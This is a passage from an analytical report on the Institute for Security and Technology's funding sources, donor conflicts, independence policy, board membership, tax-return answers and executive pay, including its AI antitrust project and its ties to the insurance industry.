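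Published figures don't show that AI money has replaced cybersecurity money. Newmark's $3.2 million is the largest single gift to IST whose amount is public, and more than ten times Open Philanthropy's grant for chip controls. But non-government grants totaled $9.3 million in 2025, so at least $6 million came from other donors even if IST counted all of Newmark's gift that year. AI funders may have given much of that, but how much is not public.

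The change in donors also affects how freely IST can spend. Hewlett's support in 2020 and 2023 was for general purposes or for a whole program, so IST could redirect it as threats changed. Most of the newer money whose purpose is known is for named projects. IST can decline grants for projects it doesn't want to do, but it may struggle to continue work on a subject that has no funder.

IST's work on digital media and society may be an example. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, supported IST's project on generative AI and social identity in 2023 but isn't among the named supporters for 2025. By late 2026, the earlier project on digital media and democracy was missing from IST's project menu. IST has not explained whether the funding or the interest went first.

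### Governments and companies

Governments pay for little of IST's work. Foreign governments gave $129,522 in 2022, $184,415 in 2023 and $201,263 in 2025, about 2% of that year's revenue. The German and Swiss foreign ministries have supported CATALINK, the crisis hotline project, and a Canadian government program was also a supporter in 2025.

US government grants to IST fell from $175,028 in 2022 to $23,562 in 2023 and to nothing in 2025. In December 2024 IST still thanked the State Department for supporting the Ransomware Task Force through an international forum. Without federal grants, IST can more easily criticise federal agencies, but it depends more on private donors.

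Company money is harder to measure. The 2025 list names Amazon Web Services, Banco Santander, Coalition, Mastercard, Meta, Microsoft and Zscaler. IST also thanked Bank of America and Palo Alto Networks when it announced funding for the Ransomware Task Force in December 2024. Google is listed as a supporter for 2023 and 2024, and its charitable arm, Google.org, chose IST as one of nine recipients in the first round of a fund for responsible AI.

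IST's annual reports don't say how much individual companies give. The 2025 accounts classify about 96% of revenue as "non-government grants", which could come from companies or foundations. Some donors are anonymous, and some listed donors are intermediaries, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, that hold money for other donors and pay it out on their advice. Readers therefore can't tell whether companies supply 3% or 30% of IST's income.

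Several of these companies have a commercial interest in what IST studies. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler sell security products, and IST advises organisations to strengthen their security. Microsoft and Mastercard fund the Ransomware Task Force and have people on its steering committee. Coalition sells cyber insurance combined with security tools. In April 2025 IST published a study by Sophia Mauro and Taylor Grossman on the rules against bundling other services with insurance, and Coalition supported IST that year. This support is relevant to weighing the study's argument, but it doesn't show that Coalition paid for the study or influenced it.

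### The AI antitrust project

The conflict could be sharper in IST's project on competition law, which concerns what a court should do after finding that an AI company broke the law. On the project's page, *AI Antitrust and National Security*, IST suggests that breaking up an AI lab, or making it share data or open its systems to rivals, could disrupt work that national security depends on. It wants a framework for deciding when judges should take this into account. It denies that companies important to security should escape scrutiny, or that security should override economic concerns.

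Large technology companies would welcome a respectable version of this argument. Google told the Justice Department that forcing it to sell its Chrome browser and limit its AI investments could harm national security (Ilsley-Greene, 2025, *Q&A*). Google had supported IST in the two previous years. Meta and AWS supported IST in 2025, when federal antitrust suits were pending against Meta and Amazon, AWS's parent. Those suits weren't about AI.

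IST names no funder on the project's page. The money could come from general funds, a foundation grant or a company's gift. IST has publicly thanked the funders of its work on chip controls, SL5, CATALINK and UnDisruptable27, and could easily do the same here. The page contains questions rather than recommendations, so there is no conclusion yet to check for bias.

IST's staff have so far said little that helps Google. Gabrielle Tran, who works on the project, told Ilsley-Greene that antitrust law is fundamentally about competition and consumer welfare, and that courts have treated security as secondary unless it bears directly on competition. She said other bodies, such as the government committee that reviews foreign investment, are better placed to judge security in foreign investment and mergers. She also expected more companies to raise security in their defense, which is a good reason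 for someone other than the companies to study such claims.

The choice of question is more worrying than anything Tran said. IST asks how a remedy might damage security, but leaving a dominant company intact might damage it too, for example if the armed forces came to rely on a supplier they could not replace. Because the project takes no position on market structure, it may give that possibility too little attention. A donor could benefit from this framing without asking for any changes to the research. This doesn't show that a donor chose the framing, but it makes naming the funder more important for this project than for any other at IST.

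### The policy on independence

IST's published *Intellectual Independence Policy* commits it to keeping control of sponsored work and accepting money only from donors who don't try to influence its research or recommendations. IST also promises to publish its donors, its audited accounts and its tax returns. This is a sound basic standard, and staff can cite it if a donor asks for changes.

The policy deals with interference by a donor after the gift, which is the easier problem. It sets no limit on how much of IST's income may come from one donor or industry, and doesn't require each publication to name its funder. It also includes no outside check and doesn't specify who decides whether a donor has interfered. Nor does it address the possibility that a researcher who hopes for a second grant may avoid an unwelcome conclusion without any pressure from the donor.

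IST also writes in the policy that it does not "adopt or advocate positions on particular matters". That is hard to reconcile with its work, because it has urged changes to the federal fund for school broadband and has spent years pressing governments to adopt its ransomware recommendations. The policy states that IST does not engage in "lobbying or activities that would require" registration under the law on agents of foreign governments. This could mean that IST does no lobbying at all, or just none that would require it to register. It would help if IST clarified which it means, since it takes money from foreign ministries and advises Congress.

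## Who sits on the board and what it oversees

IST's board of directors, which had eleven unpaid members in June 2026, is responsible for running the organization. Donors can stop supporting IST, but they do not run it.

### What a charity's board must do

The board of an American charity hires the chief executive and sets the pay, approves the budget, oversees the audit and deals with conflicts of interest. Directors owe the charity two legal duties, care and loyalty. The Hewlett Foundation's *Board Guiding Principles* (2021) describes the duty of care as using the care a reasonable person would use in a similar situation. The duty of loyalty means acting in the organisation's best interest, not one's own or anybody else's. For example, if a director of a food bank owns a trucking company that wants the food bank's delivery contract, the board must get other quotes to meet its duty of care,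 and the director must declare the interest and stay out of the vote to meet the duty of loyalty.

Form 990 has questions about independence, conflicts of interest, pay and the audit, but not about whether the board approved a budget or how it judges the chief executive's performance. These are IST's main answers for 2024, from the copy of the return on Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings.

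| Question | IST's answer |
|---|---|
| Voting members of the board | 10 |
| Independent voting members | 10 |
| Family or business relationships among directors and executives | No |
| Full return sent to every director before filing | No. "Ceo and board chair review before submission." |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Yes |
| Yearly disclosure of interests | Yes |
| Regular monitoring of the policy | Yes. "The organization maintains compliance through routine board meetings." |
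| Independent review of the chief executive's pay | Yes. "Executive officer's compensation is set by the board of directors." |
| Independent audit, with a committee to oversee it | Yes |

The count of independent directors may be off by one. The return names only nine unpaid directors, and the IRS does not treat a paid chief executive, such as Reiner, as independent. For 2022, IST reported seven voting members, six of them independent. Those figures match the directors listed if Reiner had a vote and the three directors missing from the next return had left by the end of the year. If he also had a vote in 2024, nine of the ten members were independent. The difference hardly affects the board's independence, but a director who saw the whole return before filing might have caught it.

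IST also reported no lobbying in 2022 or 2024. For both years, it answered "no" to a question about whether it had lobbied or chosen the spending test for lobbying. Its 2025 return should show whether it counts any of its work on the school broadband fund as lobbying.

### The money in the board's care

The 2024 return shows that the directors oversaw $3,231,803 in unrestricted funds and $1,175,569 in donor-restricted funds at the end of the year. Unrestricted funds grew by $177,830 during the year while restricted funds fell by $1,040,615, so the deficit came from spending down money that donors had already set aside for particular work or periods. The unrestricted funds would have covered almost nine months at that year's rate of spending.

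The return also shows that the $455,000 in sponsorship money IST paid out in 2024 went to Metaculus, which runs a forecasting website. IST passed on another $261,580, apparently from Craig Newmark's foundation, to two cybersecurity charities, the Shadowserver Foundation and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Excluding all three payments, IST spent about $3.7 million that year, rather than the $4.0 million left after subtracting only the sponsorship.

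Government grants were $691,011, or 19% of revenue, compared with 2% to 7% in 2022, 2023 and 2025, so IST's dependence on governments varies more than it would appear from those other years alone.

### The eleven directors

The table combines the names on IST's *Board of Directors* page in June 2026 with those in the tax returns on ProPublica's page, which lists directors from 2019 onwards.

| Director | Background | First return |
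|---|---|---|
| Michael McNerney, chair | Cybersecurity executive with ties to the insurer Resilience; former Pentagon adviser | 2019 |
| T.J. Rylander | General partner at the investment firm Next47 | 2019 |
| Jason Kichen | Chief information security officer at the software company Tricentis | 2019 |
| Adean Mills Golub | Founder of the data company Hometree; start-up investor | 2021 |
| Katherine Johnson | Head of personnel, legal affairs and compliance at the technology company Storj | 2022 |
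| Eli Sugarman | Director of special projects at the Hewlett Foundation | 2022 |
| Robin Fontes | Retired major general; defense consultant | 2023 |
| Suriya Jayanti | Former diplomat; head of Denetek, which develops small nuclear reactors | 2023 |
| Andrew Boyd | Former head of the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence | 2024 |
| Sheetal Patel | Retired senior CIA officer; consultant | Not in a return up to 2024 |
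| Kiran Sridhar | Start-up founder; former head of strategy at Resilience | Not in a return up to 2024 |

The board is strongest in national security and the cybersecurity business. At least six directors have worked for the armed forces, the CIA, the Pentagon or the State Department, and several have run or invested in technology companies. Johnson's compliance experience is useful because the board has to oversee audits and conflicts of interest.

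The board seems to have little experience in AI research. No director is listed as an AI researcher, although Patel ran a CIA center whose work included AI and quantum computing, and Golub has invested in AI start-ups. The board needs to judge whether the staff should take on work such as the SL5 standard and whether they are doing it well. With AI now a separate portfolio, at least one director who has trained or tested large models would help. However, having no one from a leading AI laboratory avoids a potential conflict of interest, since IST is asking those laboratories to spend money on security.

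The board also has few members from civil society. Sugarman comes from philanthropy and, according to his IST biography, serves on the boards of two other nonprofits, Girl Security and the online safety group ROOST. No board member's listed job is at a hospital, school or water utility, the institutions that IST's cybersecurity projects are meant to protect. IST can invite people from these institutions into working groups, but working group members have no say over its budget or chief executive.

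### Who left and who joined

Three of the seven directors who served in 2019 remain: McNerney, Rylander and Kichen. Leslie DeWitt does not appear in the 2020 return. Dan Berkenstock, Deborah Gordon and Heather Richman last appear in the return for 2022, when Johnson and Sugarman joined. Of the five directors who joined after that, Fontes came from the military, Boyd and Patel from the CIA, and Jayanti from the diplomatic service. The board therefore gained much of its government security experience fairly recently.

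Every tax return since 2019 lists McNerney as chair, and he still held the post in June 2026. His IST biography also calls him a co-founder, though he is not among the co-founders in IST's list of founding allies. His long service gives the board continuity, but he and Reiner have worked together since the early years and are the two people who review the tax return, so much of the job of questioning them falls to the other directors. Eight of those directors joined in 2021 or later. Gordon was treasurer until 2021, and no return since then lists a director as treasurer.

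### Boards that only advise

The best-known people associated with IST have often sat on bodies other than its governing board. In August 2020, the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) announced a seven-member Strategic Advisory Board that included Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. DeWitt, whom IST described as another co-founder, moved there from the governing board. The advisers were to point out trends in security and technology that deserved IST's attention. They did not set Reiner's pay or approve the accounts, and being listed on a website does not show that they checked how IST spent its money.

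It is unclear how long that group stayed active. When Boyd joined the governing board in February 2024, Reiner said he would help establish "a new, world class Strategic Advisory Board", which suggests that the earlier group had lapsed or needed replacing. Boyd votes as a director and, separately, gives advice as head of the panel.

IST also has adjunct advisors, who help its staff with particular subjects, and advisory groups for individual projects, such as one on trust and safety that it introduced in March 2024. The Ransomware Task Force's steering committee similarly guides a project but does not govern the institute.

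### Directors' ties to donors and industries

Sugarman has worked twice for the Hewlett Foundation, which has funded IST. He managed its Cyber Initiative in 2019, according to a BSidesLV conference biography, and the initiative gave IST $400,000 in February 2020. When he joined IST's board in March 2022, he worked for the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta. Hewlett's $1 million grants of June 2022 and April 2023 therefore came while he was an IST director but not a Hewlett employee. He returned to Hewlett in April 2025, and the foundation mentioned his seat on IST's board in its announcement.

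So none of the Hewlett grants to IST with a published date falls in the period when Sugarman has held both positions. That could change, because in July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a $100 million program on emerging technology and security, including AI, for which IST would be a natural applicant. If IST applied, Sugarman would have a duty to IST while working for the foundation deciding whether to fund it. As a safeguard, Hewlett's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) refers to guidelines for approving staff service on the boards of grantees.

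A fund in Golub's name appears to be among IST's supporters for 2025. Charities often ask their directors to give, and such gifts usually raise little concern. This one would matter more if it were large enough for IST to depend on, but IST's donor list doesn't include amounts.

The insurance ties matter more because they concern IST's recommendations as well as its fundraising. IST's biography of McNerney lists him as Resilience's senior vice president for security, while an apparently newer profile from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) lists him as a senior advisor to the company. Sridhar used to be Resilience's head of strategy. Resilience supplied the claims data for IST's test of its ransomware safeguards. Coalition, another cyber insurer, has funded IST, and its executive Michael Phillips co-chairs a working group of the Ransomware Task Force.

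IST advises governments on ransom payments and has published research on what insurers may sell alongside a policy, and both subjects affect insurers' profits. Directors, a donor and a working group leader all have ties to the insurance industry, so the lack of a director from a hospital or school matters more.

Other directors have interests close to IST's subjects. Jayanti's company develops reactors, and IST has a project on energy security. Boyd sat on the boards of two technology companies, RedLattice and Censys, when he joined. None of these connections is evidence that a director changed IST's work for private benefit. In its 2024 return, IST reported no loans to insiders and no business transactions with its directors, their relatives or companies they controlled.

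The usual reply is that such ties are common and that charities manage them. People who know cybersecurity tend to work in it, and a board without them would be less able to supervise IST. The Packard Foundation's *2024 Trustee Conflict of Interest Policy* sets out the standard method: trustees disclose their interests, those with a conflict withdraw, and the others decide.

That method works well when the board votes on a contract or grant, but less well for research, because staff may choose a topic and write a paper without any board vote from which a director could withdraw. A note in the paper would be more useful. For example, a study of insurance rules could mention that IST's chair advises an insurer and that another insurer funds IST.

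IST says in its tax return that it has a conflict-of-interest policy, collects disclosures every year and monitors compliance. It also says the public can get its governance documents on request or through a public register. But the independence policy on its website deals mainly with donors and has no rule on when a director must step aside. Readers can see that IST has a procedure, but not how it has applied the procedure to Hewlett or the insurers. Publishing the conflict-of-interest policy and a short list of directors' outside interests would take little effort and answer most questions about how IST handles conflicts.

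### Pay

The directors are unpaid, and the 2024 return lists each as working an average of one hour a week. Reiner received $324,624 in reportable pay that year, up 22% from $265,153 in 2023. He also received $41,801 in other compensation, including benefits and retirement contributions, for a total of $366,425.

His base pay in 2024 was $226,624, and the other $98,000 of his reportable pay was a bonus or some other taxable payment. In 2022 his reportable pay was $206,201, all of it base pay, which was slightly less than Stifel's $213,684. Much of the increase since then has therefore come from payments other than base pay.

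IST has also become a larger organisation to run. Reiner's reportable pay was about a third of all spending in 2019 and 7% in 2024. This growth makes the pay increase easier to understand but does not show whether the amount was right. IST reported on its tax form that independent people approved the pay, compared it with pay elsewhere and recorded their reasons. Its one-sentence explanation does not name the organisations used for comparison, which an outsider would need to judge the figure.

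### Charity Navigator's checklist

Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, lists seven accountability items for IST on an undated page. IST passes six: it reports its website on its tax form; has financial statements, an audit committee and a policy on keeping records; and reports no serious misuse of assets and no loans to or from officers. These are basic checks, and they rest largely on what IST reports about itself. Having an audit committee, for instance, doesn't show how closely its members question the accounts.

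IST fails the seventh item because it does not post its tax form on its own website. It does make the form public, as its independence policy promises, by supplying it on request and through Candid, a charity information service. The failure is therefore minor, and IST could fix it by adding a link.
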